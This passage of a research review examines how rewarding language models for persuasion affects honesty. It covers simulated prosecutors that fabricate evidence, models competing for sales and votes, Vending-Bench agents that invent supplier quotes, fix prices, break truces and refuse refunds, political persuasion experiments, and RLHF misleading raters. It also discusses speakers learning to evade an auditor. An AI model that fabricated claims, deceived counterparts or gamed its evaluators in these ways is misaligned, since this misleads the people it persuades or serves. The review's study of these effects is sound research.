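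Most of the reduction came from coercive strategies. Distortive strategies, which include fabrication and misrepresentation, were harder to remove. This may be partly because the penalty counts each kind of strategy only once per dialogue. A prosecutor that invents six pieces of evidence loses 0.3, the same as one that invents a single piece. Suppose each invention adds 0.2 to the juror's belief. One invention then brings a net loss of 0.1, but two bring a net gain of 0.1 and three a net gain of 0.3. Penalising every fabricated claim would remove this advantage of repetition.

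The penalty makes the prosecutor less persuasive, but that doesn't necessarily harm the juror. The prosecutor's task is to win a conviction in every case, and the reported results measure the juror's belief, not whether the verdicts were right. If the penalty leaves the juror less sure about a weak case, the juror may be better off.

The Gutteridge case also shows that a penalty of this kind can miss misleading omissions. A 4B model trained with guidance, GPT-5.4-mini's demonstrations and the penalty argued the case from the listed evidence, with no note or video. The juror reached 0.35 after the first argument and 0.82 after the second, and voted to convict. Neither argument mentioned the testimony of Ackerman's wife, who said she had carried the bag into the front room and put it on her own bed. A prosecutor can mislead by leaving something out, as Tarsney's car manufacturer does with its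 safety award, and this penalty does nothing to discourage that.

### One model as juror and auditor

The same Qwen model played the juror, audited the dialogues for the results and, in the penalty experiments, decided which strategies to penalise. The auditor could therefore have missed invented documents that convinced the juror, but this is less likely than it sounds because the auditor, unlike the juror, had the evidence list. Its instructions were also conservative, so it counted a claim as fabricated only if the claim introduced a specific new person, object, document, date or number, and it put doubtful cases in other categories.

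Computer science doctoral students reviewed the auditor's verdicts on 30 dialogues and agreed with 95% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.81. But the dialogues came only from the untrained models and from models trained with guidance and the penalty. The check did not cover the prosecutors trained on belief alone, which produced the main rise in fabrication. The students also saw the auditor's verdicts before giving their own, which may have raised the agreement.

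With the penalty, the worry is that a speaker trained against an auditor can learn to evade it instead of giving up the behaviour. The human check included penalised models at 100 steps and found no general breakdown in the auditor's judgement. But it covered only 30 dialogues across four models, so it could easily have missed a new kind of evasion.

The main pattern held with another size of prosecutor and another juror. Qwen3-14B also became more misaligned when rewarded for belief alone, and combining demonstrations with a penalty again gave a better balance. The remedies compared similarly when DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model from another developer, played the stubborn juror. All the trained prosecutors are small by current standards. A larger model might recognise its inventions more often, but the recognition experiment gives little reason to expect that this alone would stop it from inventing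 things.

### Persuaders without an evidence list

Other researchers have rewarded models for changing a simulated listener's mind without a list to check the claims against. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) describes training a 3-billion-parameter model to argue for claims taken from debate forums and similar collections. A frozen 8-billion-parameter Llama model acted as the listener and rated its support for each claim from 1 to 7. Over three rounds, the average gain in support rose from 0.21 points before training to 0.38 afterwards. The improvement carried over to two other listening models, so the speaker had not just learned the quirks of one listener. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model without this training, gained 1.27 points.

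Cheng and You say their framework focuses on truthful persuasion, and they told the listener that the speaker uses information "objectively", but the reward depended only on the listener's rating. In one example, the claim is that ice melts into water when heated enough, and the listener starts out neutral. The untrained speaker gives a short and broadly correct explanation, and the listener stays neutral. A trained speaker gives a longer one that falsely states that heating ice gradually raises its melting point, and the listener begins to lean towards the claim.

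In this pair of transcripts, a frozen listener moves towards a true conclusion after hearing a partly false explanation, as happened in Among Us. Simulated listeners can also behave unlike human ones, since few people need persuading that ice melts. A single pair of transcripts cannot show that training made the speaker less accurate.

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, rewarded their speaker after every turn as well as at the end. After each reply, software put three yes-or-no questions to the listener, in a copy of the conversation that the speaker never saw. The questions asked whether the speaker understood the listener's worries, whether the speaker was persuasive, and whether the listener felt more open to the proposal. If B is the average, over the three questions, of the listener's probability of "yes" minus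 its probability of "no", a turn earned

(B after the turn − B before it) / 2.

With these rewards, a 4B model won full acceptance in 52.5% of test conversations, against 35.8% for the best version trained without them. The listener was also less passive than the Old Bailey juror. It had a hidden reason for resisting, such as a threat to its identity, and was instructed to become immune to any strategy that the speaker repeated more than twice without progress. This discourages nagging, but none of the three questions is about whether the speaker told the truth. Rewarding single turns could even make fabrication easier to learn, because the reward for a successful false claim goes to the turn that contains it.

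Wei and colleagues also cite *Learning to Persuade Exposes How Easily LLMs Abandon Correct Beliefs* (Bozdag, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026), whose title suggests a weakness in the listener.

### How far simulated jurors resemble people

The trained prosecutors might persuade people less than these scores suggest if people would not believe what the juror believed. Cheng and You asked 45 people to read 149 conversations and judge the simulated listener's changes of mind. The readers found the direction of the change reasonable in 77% of conversations after the first round and in 85% after the third. They rated the reasonableness of its size at about 5 out of 7. The listener's reactions therefore look plausible to an observer, but the same people might have reacted differently if they had been listening themselves.

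Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, compared models with users of the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, who post an opinion and mark any reply that changes it. The researchers built 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one that had changed the poster's mind and one that had not. Eight models played the poster and judged each reply separately. They were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Cohen's kappa between models and people ranged from 0.079 to 0.178.

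Part of this gap may be noise, since another person reading the same reply might also fail to predict the poster's reaction. But some of the differences were systematic. People responded better to replies that added new content, while the models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post. The models also gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. An invented forensic expert is a sign of credibility, so a prosecutor trained on a model may come to rely on such figures more than it would if trained on human listeners.

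Chen and colleagues found that the models agreed with one another considerably more than they did with people. This makes the test with DeepSeek as the juror less reassuring, because a tactic that works on two language models may exploit something they share that people lack.

Cheng and colleagues looked at how models weigh evidence in the Old Bailey cases themselves. A juror who follows Bayes' rule should reach the same belief whatever order the evidence comes in. All six models they tested convicted more often when the most incriminating evidence came first, even with instructions to follow Bayes' rule. People often depart from the rule too, but not all in the same way. One standard description, Grether's model, sets

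odds of guilt after the evidence = (odds before)^α × (strength of the evidence)^β,

where the strength is how many times likelier the evidence is if the defendant is guilty. Bayes' rule is the case in which α and β are both 1.

Suppose a juror starts with a 10% belief in guilt, or odds of 1 to 9, and hears evidence that is nine times as likely if the defendant is guilty as if the defendant is innocent. A Bayesian juror moves to 50%. A juror who underreacts to evidence (β = 0.5) moves only to 25%, and one who gives too little weight to the starting odds (α = 0.5) moves to 75%. The prosecutor's reward for the same honest argument would be 0.40, 0.15 or 0.65 respectively, so the choice of juror affects which arguments training reinforces.

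Large models could follow such formulas when Cheng and colleagues put them in the prompt, but small models needed further training to do so reliably. The researchers also estimated α and β for real judges from the verdicts in 56,623 cases. The stronger models matched the historical verdicts roughly 4.7% to 9.1% better when prompted with these estimates than when prompted with a description of a judge's persona. Speakers trained against a mixture of such jurors changed beliefs 2.5% to 12% more than speakers trained only against Bayesian ones, even when the listener was GPT-5-mini. Training against more realistic jurors may therefore make a prosecutor more persuasive without making it more honest.

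Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their juror may not respond as people do. It could be easier or harder to persuade than a person. A human juror would probably have dismissed the surveillance video, and *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger models and reasoning models were harder to persuade. But a person who could not see the evidence, and had been assured that everything in it was true, would find a plausible handwritten note just as hard to check as the simulated juror did. The game also had no defence lawyer, who in a real trial could have asked to see the note.

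## Models trained to win customers, voters and readers

Unlike the prosecutor in the Old Bailey game, sellers, election candidates and people who post news online have rivals, and an audience that turns one of them down often goes to another. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models in simulated contests for sales, votes and likes. They report that the models became more successful and more dishonest, and they call this a bargain that trades alignment for competitive success.

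### How the contests worked

El and Zou used two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each task, a model received 1,024 real texts: descriptions of electronics on Amazon, biographies of candidates for the US Congress, or news articles. It wrote two competing messages about each text. GPT-4o-mini then simulated 20 people with different personas, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each simulated person read both messages, wrote down some thoughts and chose a message.

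The customers saw the pitches but not the original product description, so they had nothing to check the pitches against. Their instructions also said that they would buy one of two products, so a pitch only had to beat the other pitch.

The simpler training method, rejection fine-tuning, takes the message that most of the 20 people chose, along with the reasoning the model wrote before it, and trains the model to reproduce both. This is close to a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for winning and 0 for losing. The other method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict what each person thought. Its loss is

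L = −log π(m* | a) − Σ log π(tᵢ | a, m₁, m₂),

where a is the source text, m₁ and m₂ are the two messages, m* is the winner and tᵢ is what person i thought. Without the sum, this is the loss for rejection fine-tuning. A choice gives credit to everything in the winning message, whereas a comment can point to the sentence that worked.

After one pass through the training data, each trained model competed against its untrained version on 1,024 new texts. Another model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for misconduct.

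### Relative and absolute rates

The abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% increase in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% increase in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The absolute rates look much less dramatic. The table gives the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged and, in brackets, how many percentage points the trained model's win rate was above 50%.

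| Flagged behaviour | Model | Untrained | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% (+0.08) | 1.27% (+0.52) |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% (+6.26) | 2.60% (+5.93) |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% (+2.41) | 7.23% (+3.04) |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% (+4.16) | 6.41% (+4.87) |
| Populism in elections | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% (+2.41) | 29.87% (+3.04) |
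| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% (+4.16) | 24.97% (+4.87) |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% (+5.44) | 4.79% (+7.51) |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% (+2.82) | 5.53% (+2.43) |
| Unsafe encouragement on social media | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% (+5.44) | 1.86% (+7.51) |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% (+2.82) | 1.37% (+2.43) |

The abstract gives success in percentage points and misconduct as a relative change, which makes a modest gain seem to come with an enormous rise in misconduct. The 188.6% figure is Qwen's rise from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. This nearly threefold increase is worrying, but more than 95% of the posts still passed. Under the same method, Llama also became more successful, while its misconduct rate fell from 7.78% to 5.53%.

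Only the social media headline result comes from a single trained model. The sales result combines Llama's gain under rejection fine-tuning with its rise in misrepresentation under text feedback. The election result combines Llama's gain with Qwen's disinformation.

In two cases, the models do not seem to have gained success by becoming less honest. In sales, Qwen's misrepresentation under rejection fine-tuning rose from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to 15, but its win rate barely changed. On social media, Llama's posts got more likes and contained fewer invented numbers.

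Even where the win rate and the share of flagged messages both rose, the flagged messages can explain only a small part of the gain. Suppose each additional flagged post by Qwen would have had an even chance of winning without its invented number and was certain to win with it. The extra 3.13% of posts would then account for about 1.6 points of the 7.5-point gain in win rate. For Llama's sales pitches under text feedback, the same calculation gives 0.16 points out of 5.9. Most of the gain must have come from something else, possibly better writing or misleading claims that the detector missed.

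Some of the smaller changes may be noise. El and Zou ran the detector three times on each set of messages. For Llama's sales pitches, it flagged 1.76%, 2.54% and 2.54% before training, and 2.73%, 2.54% and 2.54% after text feedback. These repeats show how much the detector's results vary, but not how much they would vary between training runs.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town. The models again won more often. In relative terms, misrepresentation rose by an average of 18.0% and populism by 19.3%. Election disinformation did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. Llama's misrepresentation under text feedback rose from 2.44% to 3.58%, and this time all three readings after training were higher than all three before it. Qwen's disinformation on social media again reached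 4.79% under text feedback, but fell under rejection fine-tuning.

The untrained models' results also indicate noise. Llama's rate of social media disinformation before training was 7.78% in one experiment and 5.86% in the other, even though these models' prompts contained nothing about the audience. That gap is almost as large as the fall after training.

El and Zou report no control model trained on randomly picked messages. Such a control would show how much of the change comes from the audience's preferences and how much from fine-tuning a model on its own writing. Small absolute changes are also expected after a single pass, because by Shapira and colleagues' formula, training increases a behaviour this rare only slightly, even if audiences prefer it.

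### What the detectors counted

El and Zou's detectors are GPT-4o prompts, and they don't all measure dishonesty. The disinformation detector flags any number that is not in the source text. It catches a post that gives the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the figure in the article is "at least 78", but it would also flag a correct figure that the model added from its training data, and it would miss a false claim without a number. The populism detector looks for language such as "take back" or "the system is broken". El and Zou argue that such language oversimplifies issues and divides people. They may be right, but a candidate can use it without misstating a fact.

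The sales detector checks for unfair or deceptive practices, following US consumer law. In one of its clearer examples, the trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description never mentioned silicone. The model made this detail up, even if the case turns out to be silicone.

People checked each detector by labelling 20 messages. Their labels matched GPT-4o's on 18 of the 20 for four detectors and on 16 for the unsafe encouragement detector. That is decent agreement on a balanced sample, but most of the behaviours are rare, which makes small error rates matter more. If the sales detector wrongly passed one pitch in a hundred, the true rate of misrepresentation would be about a percentage point higher, a larger difference than any change that training produced in the main experiment. A sample of ten passed pitches would contain no such error about 90% of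 the time.

### People, and instructions to be truthful

El and Zou tested one result on people. They showed participants pairs of sales texts, one written by Llama before training and one after training with text feedback, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. Participants preferred the trained model's text in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% from simulated customers. The reported p-value of 0.00016 is probably too small, because it treats the choices as independent even though they came from only 38 people and covered only 49 pairs. Still, the skill the model learned from simulated customers seems to have carried over to people.

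It does not follow that people reward false claims. With misrepresentation at 2.6%, one would expect about one misleading text among the 49, so the participants' preference must rest almost entirely on texts that the detector would have passed. El and Zou themselves suggest that real users might penalise fabrications because they know things from elsewhere. (Experiments on political persuasion have measured more directly what happens to accuracy when a model becomes better at changing people's minds.)

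The misconduct also appeared even though every prompt told the model to be truthful. The sales prompt asked for a pitch "staying true to the provided description", and the other two asked the model to stay faithful to the biography or the facts. No model was trained without these instructions, so the experiment cannot show how much effect they had, if any. OpenAI was stricter when El and Zou tried to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini through its service, refusing the election job but not the ones for sales and social media.

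### What a rival changes

Under competition, even a speaker with a good product can lose sales by being honest. Suppose the water-filter company gets a rival, and every customer buys from one or the other. If both are honest, or both exaggerate, they split the market evenly. If only one exaggerates, assume customers divide in proportion to the success of the two pitches, 55 to 40. The exaggerator gets 58% of the sales and the honest seller 42%. Each company therefore gains 8 points by exaggerating, whatever the other does. But if both exaggerate, neither gets a larger share than if both had been honest, and every customer hears a false claim.

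The same competition can protect honesty if customers check sellers' claims. A customer who catches a lone seller exaggerating doesn't buy, but if there are two sellers, the customer can buy from the other one. On these numbers, honesty is the better strategy with two sellers once about 14% of customers check, compared with 27% for a lone seller. El and Zou's customers had no means of checking, so competition pushed sellers to exaggerate without this correction.

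El and Zou warn of a race to the bottom, but their experiment covers only the first step of one. Both messages in each training contest came from the same model, and the opponent in the tests was an untrained model that did not change after losing. A proper test would train two seller models against each other for many rounds and measure whether each one's exaggeration increased the other's.

### Current models in business

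Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the experiment. The evidence on larger, current models comes from testing how they behave in business, without training them.

*FraudBench* (Kolt, 2026) is the broadest of these studies, testing 20 models in 159 commercial scenarios taken from US court cases. Each scenario lets the model misstate or hide an important fact, such as whether a company paid for "independent" product testing, but doesn't tell it to do so. Models recommended or assisted fraud in 3.0% of cases when advising a user and 14.7% when drafting a message, and committed it in 21.4% when acting on the user's behalf. Rates for individual models ranged from almost zero to over 40%. Models concealed facts more often than they misrepresented them, which suggests that detectors like El and Zou's, built mainly to find false or unsupported statements, would miss much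 of this behaviour.

Andon Labs, a company that studies AI agents, runs a longer test called *Vending-Bench 2*. A model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, buying stock from suppliers by email, and its score is its final bank balance. In another version, the Arena, several models run competing machines at the same location.

In July 2026, Andon Labs reported on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which competed in the Arena with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot's Kimi K3. *AI Will Make a Perfect CEO One Day* (Novak, 2026) recounts that Opus 5 invented quotes from competing suppliers to negotiate lower prices. It first objected that price-fixing was illegal, then tried it anyway. It also broke 11 truces with its rivals, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Unlike an earlier version, it did not lie to customers, but it refused to give them refunds.

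Another broken agreement quickly hurt a model that kept to it. All the models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, according to the Ukrainian news report *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026). Customers benefited slightly from the deception, since the agreement would have kept prices up.

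Newer models also invent price quotes. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a can of soda but told another supplier it was paying $1.00, a price its current supplier had refused. The new supplier matched the invented price, so the false claim directly improved the model's score. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in its context or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. This test is stricter than El and Zou's and rules out most memory errors.

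However, models could succeed without lying. GPT-6 Astra had the highest solo score, $15,515, and Andon Labs says it never lied. Opus 5.5 lied to suppliers and made $9,235. Models could also succeed while refunding customers. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655 over the Arena runs and still won, while Opus 5 refunded $8.54.

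Behaviour in such a test does not show which training caused it. A model might invent a quote because earlier training rewarded it for profitable negotiation, because it learned from human writing how people haggle, or because it was told to make as much money as it can. Kolt found that, with no change in training, prompts to maximise profit increased fraud and a prompt to obey the law reduced it. A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is in a simulation. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) plausibly attributes bad behaviour to training environments that reward it, but the benchmark cannot test that explanation.

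The closest thing to such a test came when Anthropic changed its training. Novak reports that before releasing Claude Opus 4.8, the company removed training on business skills and on resisting adversarial agents, which had contributed to dishonest dealing. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that the new model showed none of the earlier models' deception, although it still fixed prices. The new model also earned much less, accepted prices about twice as high as Opus 4.7 did, and sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers.

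This fits the idea that the removed training had taught profitable dishonesty, but the same training was also meant to teach bargaining and resistance to scams. Losing those skills would reduce earnings even if lying had never made money. The versions also differed in other ways. Opus 4.8 did much better when Andon Labs lowered its reasoning effort, perhaps because it then filled its memory less often, so part of its poor result was unrelated to honesty.

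## Political persuasion tested on real people

El and Zou's voters and the juror who believed the invented confession were all language models, and real people might be harder to fool. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had language models argue about politics with tens of thousands of British adults. They then used the conversations that had changed people's minds to make other models more persuasive, and checked whether the models' claims were accurate. Several, but not all, of the methods that increased persuasion also reduced accuracy.

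### Opinions before and after

Between December 2024 and May 2025, 42,357 people on Prolific, a website that pays research participants, discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. The models ranged from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were among the most advanced at the time. The paper's figure of 76,977 participants counts people twice if they joined two of its three experiments.

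Participants rated their agreement with a political position on three scales from 0 to 100, talked with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. They could leave after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. A control group answered the same questions without a persuasive conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' final ratings, adjusted for each participant's initial rating. If the control group averages 50 and the other group 59 after this adjustment, the effect is 9 points.

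GPT-4o then extracted 466,769 checkable claims from the models' messages, and a version of GPT-4o with web search scored each one from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100. The mean score was 77, and 81% of claims scored above 50, the threshold above which Hackenburg and colleagues call a claim accurate.

To test the software, two professional fact-checkers went through 198 messages. Their scores correlated with the software's at 0.84 for accuracy and 0.87 for the number of claims. But all 198 messages came from one version of GPT-4o with no persuasion training, so the test doesn't cover the least accurate models. Scores also varied between experiments. When told to use facts, GPT-4.5 made accurate claims 56% of the time in the second experiment and 72% in the third, though both drew on the same set of issues. Comparisons within one experiment are therefore safer than comparisons between experiments.

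### Imitating success and selecting for it

Hackenburg and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to change the weights of the speaker itself. They trained two Llama models, with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters, to imitate 9,270 highly persuasive conversations from the first experiment. El and Zou's rejection fine-tuning works in much the same way, except that it trains on messages that simulated people preferred.

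The other method selected among the speaker's outputs without changing its weights. The researchers trained a separate reward model, a version of GPT-4o, on 56,283 conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be. At every turn the speaker drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest.

Selection made the Llama models more persuasive, adding 2.32 points to a baseline effect of 7.3, but it reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. The smaller model gained more, rising from 5.9 points to 9.0, about the same as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Supervised fine-tuning added only 0.26 points, which could easily be chance, but it raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 percentage points.

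Imitating persuasive conversations made the Llama models more accurate. Many of those conversations probably came from GPT-4o, so the Llama models may have picked up the habits of a more accurate model. Imitation may have done little for persuasion because how much a person's view changes depends a good deal on the person. Some of the conversations may have succeeded because the listener was open-minded. A reward model trained on tens of thousands of conversations can average out some of these differences between listeners.

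The loss of accuracy from selection looks small next to the increase in fabrication among the simulated prosecutors. The method may explain part of the difference, since choosing among 12 drafts can make any particular reply at most 12 times as likely as before, while RL can keep reinforcing it for as long as training lasts. But selection could still have greatly reduced accuracy. If one draft in ten contained a falsehood and the reward model always scored those drafts highest, the chosen reply would contain a falsehood 72% of the time. The small loss suggests that the reward model favoured false claims only weakly, if at all.

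### Prompts, size and personalisation

Hackenburg and colleagues also varied the prompt, the size of the model and the information it had about the listener. The table shows the effect of each change on persuasion, in points on the 100-point scale, and on the share of accurate claims, in percentage points. The closed models are those, such as GPT-4.5, that the researchers could not fine-tune as speakers.

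| Change | Persuasion | Accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, Llama | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Reward model, closed models, second experiment | −0.08 (not significant) | −1.20 (not significant) |
| Reward model, closed models, third experiment | +0.80 | −0.30 (not significant) |
| Supervised fine-tuning, Llama | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence | +2.29 | −10 to −16 in the most persuasive models |
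| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Ten times the computing power in initial training | +1.83 | higher |
| Personalisation | +0.43 | – |

The most effective of the eight prompts told the model to use facts and evidence. Its effect was 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two prompts based on well-known campaigning techniques did worse than the plain instruction: moral reframing, which appeals to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's views before arguing. Accuracy also fell most under the factual prompt. With it, 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts.

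By contrast, among models that the researchers had further trained in the same way, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. For models that came with their developers' own training, the link between size and persuasion was too weak to detect.

One of the two versions of GPT-4o was much more persuasive and much less accurate than the other, but this comparison provides little evidence about the effects of rewarding persuasion. OpenAI trained the versions differently, the researchers could not see the details of that training, and OpenAI may not have been trying to make the model persuasive.

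It is also unclear whether selection makes the closed models less accurate. In the third experiment, a loss in the same proportion as Llama's would have been about 0.8 points. The measured loss was 0.30 points, with a margin of error of about 0.8, so the result is consistent with either no loss or the same trade-off as Llama's. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that selection increased persuasion less here because the closed models' drafts were more alike, which left the reward model less to choose from.

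### How much of the effect is volume

Hackenburg and colleagues' main explanation for these results is information density, the number of checkable claims in a conversation. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. They estimate that the number of claims accounts for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions and 75% among models with developers' own training.

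The reward model added an average of 1.15 claims per conversation to the Llama models' replies. At 0.30 points each, those claims would account for only about 0.35 points of the 2.32-point rise in persuasion. Unless each claim had a much larger effect in these conversations, most of the gain came from something else, perhaps from which claims the reward model selected or how the replies presented them.

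Other experiments give better evidence that facts matter. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had models argue for one of the two leading candidates in elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. According to a commentary on the research, *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a model became substantially less persuasive when its prompt ruled out factual claims.

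In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) restricted the speaker's output instead. In their main experiments, a person discussed one of ten British policies with either a newer AI model or a human persuader, without knowing which. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the models moved them 4.6 points further.

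The models wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held some of the models to the debaters' length and speed, the number of claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Persuasion fell by 4.2 points, which left the models level with debaters who had practised against the AI. Because the researchers randomly assigned participants to the restricted models, this is stronger evidence that volume matters than a correlation across prompts.

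It still doesn't isolate the effect of the claims. A shorter, slower message also has less room for explanation and warmth. Participants' ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell, though only about half as much as their ratings of the arguments and of how much they had learned. If the missing claims account for the whole loss, each claim added about 0.17 points, rather less than in the earlier experiments. That would fit diminishing returns, since these conversations contained far more claims.

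### Whether a false claim persuades better than a true one

If a speaker persuades by making more claims, inaccuracy could be a by-product. A speaker that needs 25 claims may use its best-supported facts first and then fall back on weaker ones. Alternatively, the false claims could add some persuasion that true ones could not, because a speaker can make them up to fit the argument. In either case, accuracy would fall as persuasion rises.

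Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in the *Science* paper by relating the average change of opinion in each condition to the number of claims:

change of opinion = a + b × (all claims) + c × (inaccurate claims).

If inaccurate claims persuade better than accurate ones, c should be positive. It was not significantly positive in any of the three experiments. The researchers take this as support for the by-product explanation.

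If c is zero in the equation, an inaccurate claim still adds b, as much as an accurate one. It would add nothing only if c were equal to −b. The result is therefore evidence against falsehood having a special power to persuade, but it doesn't mean that the false claims in these conversations had no effect.

In a second test, the researchers told the larger Llama model to use fabricated information. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.51 points compared with the normal factual prompt, while its persuasive effect fell by 0.73 points, a difference that could be due to chance. This was a weak test because the instruction added only about one inaccurate claim for every four conversations of ten claims each.

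The experiments with debaters give more direct evidence that listeners respond to false claims. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the total number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims for 75%. If only accurate claims persuaded people, the number of accurate claims should have been the better predictor. With 13 groups, the gap is not decisive, but participants' ratings support the same conclusion. The share of a speaker's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the speaker had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot.

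The causal effect of a single false claim remains uncertain because neither study randomly varied whether claims were true while holding their number and length fixed. But the evidence suggests that true and false claims persuade listeners about equally, which is enough to create a problem for training. A speaker rewarded for changing opinions could run out of reliable facts and keep earning reward with unreliable claims.

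The most persuasive conversations in the *Science* paper show the same pattern. To estimate what a determined campaigner could achieve, the researchers used software to select 500 conversations with the most promising combinations of model, prompt, personalisation and training. These moved opinions by 15.9 points on average, compared with 9.4 for all conversations. The models made an average of 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% across all conversations. The 500 conversations therefore contained over three times as many accurate claims as usual, and about seven times as many inaccurate ones.

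The main outcome was participants' agreement with a position, which doesn't show whether they were better informed afterwards. A count of inaccurate claims would also miss selective arguments of the kind Tarsney describes. David Rand, a senior author of both the *Science* paper and the election experiments, tells AIhub that arguments made of accurate claims "can still mislead by omission".

### Differences between sides and between models

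In the election experiments, Lin and colleagues found that models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. The researchers had told the models to be truthful and given them the same task on both sides. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai attribute the difference to imbalances in what the models "know".

Training can only reinforce false claims that a speaker already makes, so the same reward for persuasion might reduce accuracy more on one side of an election than on the other. This experiment doesn't show whether that happens, because nobody trained the models on persuasion.

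The effects on voters were moderate. In *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, Bailey and Torres (2025) report that a conversation of about six minutes with a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, which may have put them on their guard. They had also agreed to the conversation, and few voters agree to talk with a campaign.

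Accuracy also varied widely among the models that competed with debaters and other human persuaders. Some were more accurate on average than the people, and others were far less accurate. It is encouraging that a model can match people on accuracy while arguing for a side. But the participants couldn't spot inaccurate claims, so developers would have to push for accuracy through training, prompts or checks on what the model says.

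### Opinions, actions and time

A campaign may care more about what people do than what they think. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, used models to ask British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, a conversation with a persuasive model made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign than a conversation on a neutral topic did.

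The factual prompt was among the best at changing opinions of the petition, but it increased signing by 16.2 points, the least of the eight prompts. Prompts that helped people plan how they would act, or that built up from small commitments to larger ones, increased signing by about 21 points, and a prompt that let the model combine all the strategies increased it by 23.7. A strategy's effect on opinion had no detectable relationship with its effect on signing.

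A speaker trained to win signatures may therefore learn different habits from one trained to change opinions. It would have less reason to pack its messages with claims, so it might make fewer false ones. But fact-checking would not catch a speaker that pressed people into a commitment without saying anything untrue. The models also had most of their effect on signing among people who already supported the cause. Getting supporters to act on their views may be harmless, but neither the number of signatures nor the number of false claims shows whether they would endorse the choice on reflection.

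Most of the change in opinion wears off. In a follow-up five to ten months after the debating experiments, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. A reward based on these later opinions would favour arguments with lasting effects, which are not necessarily accurate.

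## Training on the approval of human raters

The models in the political experiments were told to persuade. In RLHF, raters judge whether an answer is good, and developers hope the model will learn to give good ones. The two setups are much alike as training, though, because an answer the rater accepts earns the same reward whether or not it deserved to be accepted. Approval is therefore a form of listener success, even when nobody set out to train a persuader.

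Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, an early and widely cited study. They found that RLHF made small models much better at convincing raters that wrong answers were right, but hardly any better at answering correctly. Critics later found faults in the training that probably account for a good part of the result.

### Being right, looking right and earning reward

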